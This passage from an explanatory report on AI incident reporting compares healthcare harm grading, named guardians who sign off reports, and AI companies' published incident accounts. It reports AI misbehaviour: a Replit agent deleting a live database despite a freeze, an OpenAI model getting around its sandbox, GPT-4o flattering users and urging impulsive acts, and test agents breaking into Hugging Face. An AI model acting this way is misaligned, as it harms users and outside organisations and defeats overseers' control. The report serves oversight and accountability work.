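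| Moderate | More care than that, but less than two extra weeks in hospital or six months of treatment | 35,221 | 4.8% |
| Severe | Permanent harm, a life-saving intervention, a shorter life expectancy or a longer need for care | 3,611 | 0.5% |
| Fatal | The patient has died and the incident may have contributed | 4,126 | 0.6% |

Fatal incidents outnumber severe ones, probably because the fatal grade requires only a possible link between the incident and the death.

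The grades cover actual harm, and under the guidance, staff should not speculate about what might have happened. If the pharmacy chain with the wrong doses were in England, its 40 drowsy customers would probably count as low harm, and the danger from the paracetamol leaflet would not affect the grade. When an incident affects more than ten people, the recorder only has to enter the worst-affected patient and can describe the others in free text, so the statistics would show one low-harm incident. The chain might not record it at all, since only 1,277 of England's 10,457 pharmacies recorded any incident in those three months.

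Psychological harm has its own scale, which runs from none to distress lasting more than six months. NHS England leaves these grades out of its statistics because it has little confidence in them while staff are still getting used to the scale. Grading the distress a chatbot causes will probably be at least as hard, since a chatbot company usually cannot see the person.

Even the grades for physical harm depend on the form. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026) compares monthly averages under the old and new reporting services. Recorded fatal incidents rose from 558 to 1,273 a month and severe ones from 642 to 1,199, while no-harm incidents rose by 3%. NHS England thinks a real increase in harm is unlikely. It suggests that staff were unfamiliar with the new service, and that under the old one somebody had checked the grades before the data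 became available. A regulator that revises its AI incident template could similarly see recorded deaths double, so running both versions side by side for a few months would be wise.

### Why England stopped investigating every serious incident

Until 2023, NHS England's Serious Incident Framework (last revised in 2015) set out which incidents NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, had to investigate. A trust had two working days to tell the body that paid for the care about an incident, and 72 hours to decide whether it was serious. That depended mainly on the harm. The trust then had 60 working days to finish an investigation, typically a root cause analysis. The paying body closed the case once it was satisfied.

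*Closing investigations* (Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 49 staff at six trusts about working this way. Many described rushing to mark cases as complete. One governance manager's trust reported 44 pressure ulcers as serious incidents in one year. Each needed its own report, and the same five or six contributory factors kept turning up. But a ward could have a sudden run of falls that nobody had to investigate because no single fall did enough harm.

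The deadline may have been only part of the problem. According to NHS England's *Serious Incident framework*, trusts no longer had to meet the 60-day limit after the pandemic began, and NHS England never reinstated it. If staff still felt bound by it, some of the pressure must have come from the paying bodies and inspectors who counted overdue cases. The interviews also took place while the NHS was already replacing the framework, which may have made people more willing to criticise it.

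NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* (2022) abolished the "serious incident" category. Trusts must still investigate some events under national rules, but otherwise they choose which incidents to study in depth according to local priorities. They can hold an after action review, a structured discussion among the people involved, or look for themes across many incidents. A trust with 44 similar pressure ulcers could study them together and spend the time saved on prevention. Full investigations now examine how tasks, equipment, surroundings and the organisation interact, which is meant to address the common criticism that root cause analysis stops too early.

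The new investigations seem better in some respects. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports from before the change with seven from after it, all from one mental health trust. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average quality score rose from 1.09 to 1.73, and the score for involving patients and families rose from 0.86 to the maximum of 2. However, the scoring tool was designed for the new kind of investigation, so part of the rise only shows that investigators followed the new instructions.

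*Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, a national report by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), found that staff welcomed the change but often lacked the skill to use the new methods. Some trusts set up teams of dedicated investigators, while staff elsewhere attended training in their own time. Many investigators still relied on written statements because they had no time for interviews. Like Challinor and colleagues, HSSIB studied how people investigate, and neither measured whether harm to patients fell.

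### How much harm hospitals miss

Measuring how much harm goes unreported requires looking for harm without using the reports. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has done this twice for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) examined a random sample of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and coders screened the medical records, and doctors then reviewed the suspicious ones and found 302 cases of harm. Investigators asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained these cases. The hospitals answered for 293 cases and had captured 40 of them (14%). Of the 18 most serious cases, which ended in death or permanent disability, they had captured two.

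Harm went unreported even though every hospital had a reporting system. Administrators thought that staff had not recognised 62% of all the cases as reportable, often because nobody had made a visible mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Staff reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 cases of harm from catheters. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews kept a list of events that staff had to report. Fear of blame also discourages reporting, but just culture would not have led staff to report events they did not recognise as reportable.

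The second study looked at patients who left hospital in October 2018. *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (Advisory Board, 2025) reports that 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 cases of harm. The hospitals had definitely captured 94 cases (about 35%) and had not captured 49%, while for the other 16% the answer was unclear. The 35% isn't fully comparable with the earlier 14%, because the second study also counted "other surveillance systems".

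Few of the captured cases led to changes. In the first study, 28 of the 40 led to an investigation and five to a policy change. In the second, hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 captured cases with enough information, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Eleven of those investigations led to improvements, as Danford (2025) reports in *Nearly half of hospital patient harm events go unreported, OIG reveals*. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had to report 15 of the 94 captured cases to an outside authority but reported five.

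The two studies also allow a rough test of whether reporting makes care safer. In 2008, 27% of the patients had suffered harm in hospital. In 2018, it was still about a quarter, even though hospitals seem to have captured at least twice the share of harm. This is weak evidence against reporting, because much else changed in ten years and some of the harm was unavoidable. It is stronger evidence that capturing more incidents does little when so few of them lead to a change.

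HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes the missed events to narrow definitions of harm and recommends shared definitions. None of its four recommendations is in effect, and the government has closed one without acting on it.

Staff notice when their incident reports lead to no change. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of the NHS before the new framework. One study surveyed 267 staff at five hospitals. Of those who had filed a report, 28% had received feedback on it and 60% had seen similar incidents happen again.

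### Weak and strong corrective actions

Safety specialists rank corrective actions by how much they depend on people behaving well. Challinor and colleagues used a version with three tiers. Administrative controls, which include training, reminders and new policies, are the weakest. Design controls, such as an alarm on a door from which a patient might try to hang themselves, are stronger because they put a barrier between people and the hazard. Elimination or substitution is the strongest because it removes the hazard or replaces it with something safer.

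Barriers are considered more reliable than reminders because they work without anyone remembering them, whereas a reminder has to work every time, even on staff who are tired or new.

| Tier | Seven older reports | Seven newer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative controls | 47 (82%) | 121 (89%) |
| Design controls | 8 (14%) | 14 (10%) |
| Elimination or substitution | 2 (4%) | 1 (1%) |

The most common recommendation, before and after the change, was to remind staff of an existing policy or standard. One newer report recommended that professionals "should demonstrate in-depth professional curiosity", but compliance with that seems hard to check.

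The seven newer reports made 15 recommendations of the two stronger kinds, against 10 in the seven older ones, but these were a smaller percentage of the total because the newer reports made far more recommendations overall. However, the trust completed 28 comprehensive investigations in the earlier year and only seven in the later one. If the seven older reports were typical, all 28 would have produced about 40 stronger recommendations. The new framework may therefore have reduced the number of stronger recommendations from full investigations, although after action reviews and other work could have made up the difference. The sample is small, and all seven newer reports concerned deaths or homicides in mental healthcare, where physical barriers are harder to devise.

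In a study that Louch and colleagues include, 22 root cause analyses produced an average of 3.5 actions each, and the researchers graded 30% of the actions as system-focused. In South Africa, *Implementation of the patient safety incident guideline in district health services* found that 16 facilities closed their most serious cases in a median of four days, but mainly responded to incidents by trying to change people's behaviour. Such actions are cheap and quick, and whoever writes the report has the power to take them.

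Reports can still lead to improvements. *PSIRF in the independent sector*, from IHPN, a trade body for private healthcare providers, describes a project that reviewed all inpatient falls together and looked at hazards in the rooms, visits to the toilet and low blood pressure after operations. The number of falls dropped from 36 in one year to 14 in the next, with about the same number of patient days. The project had no comparison group, and a provider may start such a project after an unusually bad year, so some of the drop might have happened anyway. But the team counted falls before and after the project, and few of the investigations described here seem to have made such a comparison.

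### The same ranking for AI

| Tier | A chatbot gives wrong doses | An agent deletes a live database |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Remind staff to check new instructions; tell the model to be careful about doses | Tell the agent not to change anything |
| Design | Software blocks any dose that does not match the leaflet | The agent's credentials cannot delete live data without a person's approval |
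| Elimination or substitution | The chatbot shows the leaflet's own words and never summarises a dose | The agent works on a copy and has no route to the live data |

An instruction to the model is an administrative control, like a reminder to staff, because the model may not follow it, as happened in the Replit deletion. A company can still describe it as a technical fix because it sits in the software. Adding a human reviewer is also an administrative control, since a person who approves 300 answers a day will stop reading them closely.

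By this standard, the pharmacy chain chose a weak remedy when it rewrote the chatbot's instructions. Even after 500 tests without an error, the new version's true error rate could be as high as about 0.6%, which would mean about 24 wrong doses over another 4,000 conversations. A filter that compares each dose with the leaflet would catch most of them, whatever the model wrote.

The ranking sorts actions by type, not by how well they work, so a badly built filter can be worse than a good instruction. Strong actions also have drawbacks. A chatbot that never discusses doses is safe, but it may send a worried parent to a worse source. Challinor and colleagues note that design controls suit stable hazards, and a chatbot's conversations about suicide are about as unstable as conditions on a psychiatric ward. In such cases, investigators may have to recommend weaker actions, and the report should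 then include a test result and a date for repeating the test.

### Reports on medical AI

In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices, including those that contain AI, must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which puts the reports in a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports on about 950 AI devices that reached the market from 2010 to 2023. It concluded that the system cannot properly assess whether such devices are safe and effective.

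A report to the FDA identifies the device and its maker, classifies the event as a death, an injury or a malfunction, and describes it in free text. Like the European Commission's draft template, the form suits physical products. It has no dedicated fields for the model's training data, the image or reading it received, or the software's accuracy on patients similar to the one affected. The author can include this information in the free text if the hospital kept it and the manufacturer asks for it.

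The category of malfunction also fits AI poorly. If a program that looks for tumours becomes less accurate after a hospital buys a new scanner, no single missed tumour proves that anything is wrong, because doctors and good programs miss some too. The hospital studies suggest that staff would rarely report these misses, since they tend not to report harm when nobody has visibly made a mistake. The database is therefore likely to contain far more reports of frozen screens than of confident wrong answers.

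### What carries over to other AI systems

The finding about definitions should carry over to AI companies. Hospital staff had broad instructions to report all harm and missed most of it, so an AI company that tells its employees to report "any safety concern" can expect a similar result. A short list of examples would help, such as a wrong dose, an action outside an agent's permissions, or a user who seems to be losing touch with reality. Giving feedback to the person who reported also takes little effort, though hospitals rarely did it.

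An outside audit like the Inspector General's would be harder to copy. A sample of 780 patients was enough because about a quarter of them had suffered harm. If one chatbot conversation in 10,000 does harm, an auditor would need about three million conversations to find 300 cases, so software would have to screen them first and would miss some. Hospitals also know what happened to the patient, at least until discharge. A chatbot company has a complete record of what its model wrote but usually doesn't know whether the user followed the advice.

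Clinical reporting also relies on staff being present to notice problems. Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports in the first American study, mostly about things they had noticed during ordinary care. Many people use a chatbot alone, with nobody watching whose job includes reporting harm. A complaints button is a poor substitute because a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to press it.

AI incident reporting should adopt only part of England's approach, which lets healthcare organisations choose what to investigate. Studying repeated faults together makes sense in any industry, but a company free to choose could pick the incidents that embarrass it least. An authority could require companies to report every incident above a threshold, let them group incidents with the same cause, and keep the right to select a few for full investigation.

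## Sign-off by a named guardian

One safeguard in AI incident reporting is a guardian, a named person outside the team that built the system who must approve the incident report or the system's restart. Neither Article 73 of the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires an independent person to approve the report, so the team can write it, judge it adequate and switch the system back on. AI companies mostly decide for themselves when an investigation is finished, whereas under England's old framework for serious healthcare incidents, the body that paid for the patient's care made that decision.

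### What "approved" can mean

Suppose the pharmacy chain's final report on the wrong doses ends with "Approved" and a signature. The signer may mean that the facts are accurate, including the 4,000 conversations and the 40 people who felt unwell. They may also accept the report's judgements that the incident was orange and that revision 41 and the model update together caused it. They may be allowing the assistant to answer questions about medicines again, or accepting the remaining risk on the company's behalf.

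Anyone can confirm most of the facts from logs, but judging the cause takes someone who can follow the tests. Deciding whether to restart requires predicting how the repaired system will behave. Accepting the remaining risk means deciding how much harm is tolerable, which no test can determine. Even the chain's 500 clean tests leave some risk, and somebody with a budget has to decide whether to pay to reduce it.

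A guardian could confirm that the facts in the report are correct but refuse to approve the restart. If she writes only "Approved" and the assistant gives another wrong dose in July, the chief executive can claim that she cleared the system, and she can reply that she only checked the figures.

The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, has a single affirmation covering both facts and judgements, including the incident's classification and root causes. The person filing it affirms that "the information given above is correct to the best of my knowledge". Just above that line, a disclaimer states that submitting the report is not a conclusion that it is "complete or accurate", that the system failed, or that it "caused or contributed to" the incident. An employee thus affirms that the report is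 correct, but the company can still dispute it. The disclaimer has a practical use, because a company that had to admit fault in order to file would probably file late. But the affirmation is weak evidence that anyone checked the report. Only a date follows it, with no line for a name. The disclaimer protects providers and their representatives but does not mention deployers, who can also file the form.

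The conditions for approving a restart should be written down before there is pressure to restart. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model that got around its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), and had restored access weeks later. Outsiders can judge such a decision only if they know which conditions had to be met first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a useful rule for the related decision of whether to deploy a model. The company documents why the remaining risk is acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For the pharmacy, one such condition would be another update by the model's provider, since the last update was half of the cause.

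### The people around the guardian

| Role | Job | What they can sign for |
|---|---|---|
| Incident lead | Runs the response and follows up the actions | The log and the list of actions are complete |
| Author | Collects the evidence and writes the report | The facts are accurate |
| Legal reviewer | Decides which authorities to notify, and by when | The notices meet the law |
| Guardian | Checks the report against the evidence, from outside the team | The severity and causes fit the evidence; the system may restart |
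| Executive | Pays for the repair and answers for the organisation | The remaining risk is acceptable |

The template for GOV.UK, the British government's website, requires a named incident lead because that person has duties after the incident. *Write an incident report* tells authors not to leave the field blank. The lead usually knows the event best but would make a poor guardian. At the pharmacy, more than a day passed between the first warning and the decision to switch off the feature, and a lead who caused part of that delay would be reviewing their own conduct.

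Lawyers read carefully and are used to refusing things, but a company's lawyer has to protect the company, which is often easier if the report is vague about the cause. The chief pharmacist has the right expertise but would be approving their own work, having changed the severity level twice and tested the other leaflets.

A small company can give one person several of these roles, but the guardian should not be someone who wrote the report, led the response or approved the change that failed. The executive should accept the remaining risk because they can fund a stronger repair. A guardian who accepts risk on the company's behalf starts to do management's job and will find it harder to object next time.

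### The AI Project Blueprint's Guardian

The AI Project Blueprint, the practitioner's guide that contains *Incident Response* and its severity matrix, has no official standing, but it describes the Guardian's job in some detail. Under its *Guardian Review Checklist*, the organisation formally appoints a Guardian who has no direct interest in the project's outcome. The Guardian can veto the project at each "gate", a point where the organisation decides whether to continue. High-risk systems need two people's approval. A privacy and legal officer checks compliance with data-protection law and the EU AI Act, and an "AI quality ethicist" checks for bias, quality and unsafe output.

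After someone triggers the emergency stop on a highly autonomous system, nobody may restart it without the Guardian's explicit approval. The rules in *Incident Playbooks* vary for other incidents. After a bias incident, the Guardian must approve the restart. After a fall in quality, the Guardian must validate the repair if the system affects people, which would cover the pharmacy. After a security breach, staff must notify the Guardian at the start, but the recovery steps do not mention the Guardian again. The outage procedure leaves the Guardian out. Restarting without the Guardian makes sense after a server outage, but is harder to defend after a system has leaked people's data.

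The Guardian's independence is also doubtful. The project team has to accept the appointment, so it can reject candidates until it gets an agreeable one. *Roles & Responsibilities* puts the Guardian in the project's core team and limits the veto to "hard boundaries", the things a system must never do. It also lets the chief AI officer decide at each gate whether the project continues, so it is unclear whose decision would stand if the two disagreed.

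The Blueprint's *AI Safety Checklist* sensibly lists the Guardian separately from the system's "accountable owner". However, it allows a high-risk system to go live with 29 of the 32 boxes ticked. Read literally, it allows this even if one of the three empty boxes is the Guardian's appointment.

The review checklist has signature lines for the gates and for the system's final shutdown, but none for an incident report. A gate review can end in approval, approval with conditions or rejection, and an organisation could use the same three outcomes for a restart.

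### Guardians in healthcare

The NHS has a different kind of guardian, the Caldicott Guardian, a senior person who makes sure that their organisation uses confidential information legally and ethically. NHS organisations began appointing them in 1998, the year after a review chaired by Dame Fiona Caldicott examined how the service handled patients' information. In 2021, statutory guidance from the National Data Guardian extended the role to all public bodies in English health and adult social care that handle such information, and to their contractors. An organisation can appoint one of its own staff or make other arrangements, which helps those too small to have a suitable person.

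Caldicott Guardians protect confidentiality and do not approve incident reports, but two features of the role would suit AI companies. According to the UK Caldicott Guardian Council's *The Caldicott Guardian's role*, a Guardian should ideally be as senior as the people they answer to, and should act as "the conscience of the organisation". Guardians also work closely with a separate senior officer for information risk. An AI company could similarly have different people raise objections and accept the risk.

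Clinical safety officers are closer to what an AI incident needs. They are required by two NHS standards, DCB0129 for the makers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. The officer must be a registered clinician who understands risk management, and makes sure the organisation follows its safety process. Officers usually work for the company or hospital whose software they assess, so they are not fully independent. But unlike AI engineers and safety staff, they also answer to a professional regulator that can end their careers, which gives them a reason to resist their employer.

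### Safety officers at AI companies

Anthropic has promised to have a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version of its safety policy in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), makes this officer responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer and the chief executive approve the company's Risk Reports, published every three to six months, and decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve the report.

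The officer's listed duties do not include approving incident reports, so the visa applications would not necessarily have needed this person's signature. The policy also sets stricter standards of independence for outside reviewers of Risk Reports than for the officer. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. The officer is a member of staff, and in October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. The policy does protect people who complain about the officer by requiring that at least one recipient of the complaint be a board member.

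OpenAI's safety leadership and structure changed during 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. By August, Saachi Jain was head of safety. OpenAI denied a Financial Times report that it had disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Nobody disputes that separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks. A report on an incident that began under Heidecke might therefore need Jain's signature, which is a good reason to record the post, the person and the date.

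OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, sets out guidelines for large training runs. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) describes the approval process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The team writes a safety case, a structured argument that the run is safe enough. A colleague then writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond to it. The senior reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run answers for the safety case and any incident response in performance reviews.

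The required dissent is the best part of this design because writing it takes no unusual courage. The vetoes are weaker than they look because the reviewers all work for a company that wants its training runs to succeed. The guidelines cover permission to train, so a company that adopted them could still close an incident report without giving anyone a veto.

### Whether a named signatory helps

The case for a named signatory depends on that person checking the report more carefully than an anonymous team would and having enough knowledge and evidence to find the mistakes. They must also be able to refuse to sign without suffering for it, and their refusal must stop something from going ahead.

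The claim about care is plausible but has little direct evidence. A well-known 2012 paper seemed to show that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. The same researchers failed to replicate the result in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data. Even a sound result would only have shown where to sign, leaving open whether signing helps.

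Putting one name on a report could also make people more secretive. A guardian who expects to take the blame has a reason to sign only vague statements, and colleagues who like the guardian may keep bad news from them. Just culture, which protects people who make honest mistakes, should therefore apply to the guardian as well as the people in the report. Each signature should cover only what the signer checked. These measures only partly solve the problem, because a company's promise not to punish people does not bind courts or journalists.

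A busy guardian may sign reports without checking them. Suppose a report has 40 factual entries and four are wrong. A guardian who picks five at random and traces them back to the logs has about a 43% chance of finding at least one error. With ten entries, the chance is about 70%. Ten checks might take an hour or two, which is reasonable for a serious incident but impossible for every minor one. The pharmacy could require a guardian only for orange and red incidents. It could also occasionally plant an error in a practice report to see whether the guardian finds it, since a guardian who approves every report may be receiving good reports or reading them carelessly.

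A second signature helps less than people expect. If two reviewers each miss a serious error one time in five and work independently, both will miss it 4% of the time. If the second reviewer trusts the first and signs without checking half the time, the figure rises to 12%. The hospital that implanted the wrong lens also had a double check. The Blueprint avoids some of this overlap by giving its two Guardians different questions to answer, but then only one of them is likely to notice a wrong dose.

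Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because the people who understand a system best usually helped to build it. Recording dissent partly addresses this problem. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. Senior leaders may have the most to lose from publication, so an appeal to a board member would be better. Two small companies could each provide a guardian for the other, if each gave the other's guardian access to its logs. Larger companies can bring in outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes, although these assessors evaluate models and safeguards and do not sign incident reports.

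The delay problem is easier to solve. If the pharmacy's guardian were on leave until 26 May, a 72-hour deadline counted from the pharmacist's discovery would expire four days before then. A named deputy would usually prevent this. A missing signature should never block a warning, so if neither is available, the author should send the notice marked "not yet reviewed", and the guardian can confirm or correct it later. OpenAI likewise allows an initial public notice before an investigation is complete, according to Fried and Sabin. A restart should still wait for the signature.

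A written rule that nobody may restart the system without the guardian could fail, just as Replit's agent ignored a freeze that was only an instruction in a chat. The pharmacy could set up its software so that it keeps the AI from answering questions about medicines until the guardian's account approves the restart.

### What British banking shows

The best-known test of named accountability is the Senior Managers Regime, which the United Kingdom introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. It has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Regulators approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out what that person is responsible for. If a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager, but they must show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

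In 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, published an evaluation of the regime. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own supervisor about a regime it enforces. The survey also had no comparison group, and banks had faced many other reforms since the crisis. It measured opinions about behaviour, so it could not show whether fewer customers came to harm.

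A case at the bank TSB is more useful for AI. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many lost access to their accounts. Five years later, the regulator fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its main IT supplier properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. An AI deployer's guardian could easily make the same mistake by accepting a model provider's word that it has fixed a fault.

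Regulators have penalised few senior managers under the regime, which could mean that it deters misconduct or cases are hard to prove. It also creates a lot of paperwork for firms, and in July 2025 the government proposed reforms meant to halve the burden. The evidence from banking therefore supports a modest version of the idea, with a short list of responsibilities for each person and a penalty only for failing to take reasonable steps. It does not show that signing an incident report prevents the next incident.

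### A model sign-off block

The pharmacy chain's final report could end with the block below. The names are invented, and the guardian comes from another chain under an exchange agreement.

**Incident 2026-031, final report, 12 June 2026**

| Statement | Decision | Basis and limits | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts are correct to the best of my knowledge | Yes | Website and app logs, 40 complaints, interviews with branch staff. Number of children affected unknown | Tom Reid, author, 10 June, 15:00 |
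| The severity level fits the evidence | Yes, orange | I traced ten entries to the logs and read the leaflet test results | Anita Shah, guardian, 11 June, 11:30 |
| The stated causes fit the evidence | In part | The tests support revision 41 and the model update. Nobody investigated who approved revision 41, so I do not accept the list as complete | Anita Shah, guardian, 11 June, 11:30 |
| Medicines questions may restart | Yes, with conditions | Software must first block any dose that differs from the leaflet. A pharmacist must read 50 answers a week. Approval ends if the instructions or the model change | Anita Shah, guardian, 11 June, 11:40 |
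| The remaining risk is acceptable | Yes, until 12 September | Without the new block, up to about 24 wrong doses in 4,000 conversations are compatible with the tests | Helen Marsh, chief executive, 12 June, 09:00 |

| Further entries | |
|---|---|
| Guardian's interests | Employed by another chain; no part in building the assistant, approving its instructions or handling the incident; may take objections directly to the board |
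| Deputy | David Lowe; not needed for this report |
| Legal review | Notices checked on 10 June; no changes to the facts or causes |
| Dissent | The chief pharmacist wants the assistant to quote the leaflet and never summarise a dose |
| Reply to dissent | The chief executive prefers short answers for now and will decide again by 12 September, using the weekly samples |
| Open action | The board will appoint someone to investigate the approval of revision 41 by 30 June |

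## How AI companies' published incident reports measure up

AI companies publish accounts of their incidents on their own websites in whatever form they like, so readers see only what the company chose to include. OpenAI's accounts give the author as "OpenAI", whereas the fictional pharmacy report ends with three people's signatures. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to compare with the templates. In two, a change by the company made a chatbot's answers worse. In the other two, AI agents left a test environment and reached other organisations' systems.

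### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

OpenAI published two accounts of the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter its users. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and explained the cause in a few lines, mainly that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, called it "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared three days later, and Willison compared it to "a good outage postmortem".

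The best part of the longer account explains why OpenAI's checks failed. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch. It launched the update anyway and admits that "this was the wrong call". A cautious lawyer would have cut that admission, but it is probably the most useful sentence for other developers.

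OpenAI's account is weakest on harm. OpenAI wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this raised concerns about mental health. It gave no example of a harmful answer and did not estimate how many people received one. Its only figure for scale is the 500 million weekly users mentioned in its first account, which it used to argue that one personality cannot suit everyone.

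Here is the case as a one-page report, using only those two accounts.

**Incident report: over-agreeable answers from GPT-4o, as of 2 May 2025**

| Field | What OpenAI published | What OpenAI left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Report number and type | Accounts of 29 April and 2 May | Number; whether this is the final version |
| Reporter | "OpenAI" | Name, role, contact details |
| System | ChatGPT with the GPT-4o update of 25 April | Exact model identifier; standing instructions |
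| What happened | The model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's own rules for its models discourage sycophancy | Examples; how often it happened |
| People affected | 500 million people used ChatGPT each week | How many received the update; how many came to harm; how many were children |
| Severity | Nothing | **Whole field** |
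| First warning | Expert testers' doubts before launch | Date |
| Onset | 24 April, when the rollout began (complete on 25 April) | Time of day |
| Detection | By 27 April, from user feedback and internal signals | Who noticed |
| Mitigation | New standing instructions late on 27 April | Whether they worked, and how well |
| Containment | Return to the older version, which began on 28 April and took about 24 hours | Exact end |
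| Resolution | Older version back in use | Any test showing that the behaviour had stopped |
| Cause (probable) | Several changes in combination, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Tests of each change |
| Why checks missed it | No test for sycophancy; good results elsewhere outweighed the testers' doubts | Who decided to launch |
| Corrective actions | Tests for sycophancy, and six changes to the process, such as letting behaviour problems block a launch | Owners and deadlines |
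| Authorities notified | Nothing | **Whole field** |
| Open questions | OpenAI was still working out what had gone wrong | Date of the next report |
| Sign-off | Nothing | **Whole field** |

The dates are precise enough to show that the exposure lasted about five days and that OpenAI noticed the problem within three. But if the testers' doubts count as the first sign, OpenAI detected the problem before the exposure began, and the failure was in the decision to launch.

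OpenAI could have filled most of the gaps quickly, since it knew who had made the decisions and could have chosen a severity level. Counting the people harmed would have been harder, but the company could probably have estimated the number, since six months later it estimated what share of its users showed signs of psychosis or mania. Outsiders have tried to describe the harm instead. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy was a response to a New York Times article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling".

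### Three faults that made Claude worse

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure lowered the quality of answers from its model Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, describes bad answers but no injuries, so the faults might not count as an AI incident under the stricter definitions. The postmortem is still a good example to follow for the technical part of a report.

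One fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Another put stray characters into answers, such as Thai words in a reply to an English question. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, and it sometimes made Claude drop the most likely next word. Anthropic traced this fault to December 2024, when its engineers worked around a related problem. The following August, they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug.

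Anthropic also distinguished confirmed faults from suspected ones. It had confirmed the compiler fault in one model, had user complaints consistent with it in a second, and could not reproduce it in a third. It rolled back the change in all three.

How serious the misdirected requests appear depends on the measure used. The fault affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour, but about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A company could have made the fault look smaller by publishing only the 0.8%. Anthropic published all three figures, but did not say how many people were affected or give comparable figures for the other two faults. It also did not discuss what happened to any faulty code that customers had already put to use.

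The dates in Anthropic's postmortem are less consistent. The misdirected requests began on 5 August, and Anthropic deployed a repair 30 days later, on 4 September. Users started to complain in early August, but the company didn't investigate until late August, so detection could have taken a few days or about three weeks, depending on which event counts. The postmortem also dates the change that exposed the compiler fault to 25 August in one passage and 26 August in another. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident log, lists the incident as resolved on 17 September, although according to the postmortem, published the same day, the repair had not yet reached all of Amazon's cloud service. A guardian who compared the dates would probably have found both contradictions.

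Anthropic said it was slow to detect the problem mainly because its quality tests were too noisy to pick it up and its privacy rules restricted engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported. It promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing of the live service and better debugging tools. Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new round of complaints to three different changes. The new tests evidently did not catch everything that users notice, although this does not prove that the earlier actions failed, because the causes were different.

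### OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face came out in stages over five weeks. These are the main dates, as OpenAI eventually gave them:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI sees early signs of unauthorised activity by an agent |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
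| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account |
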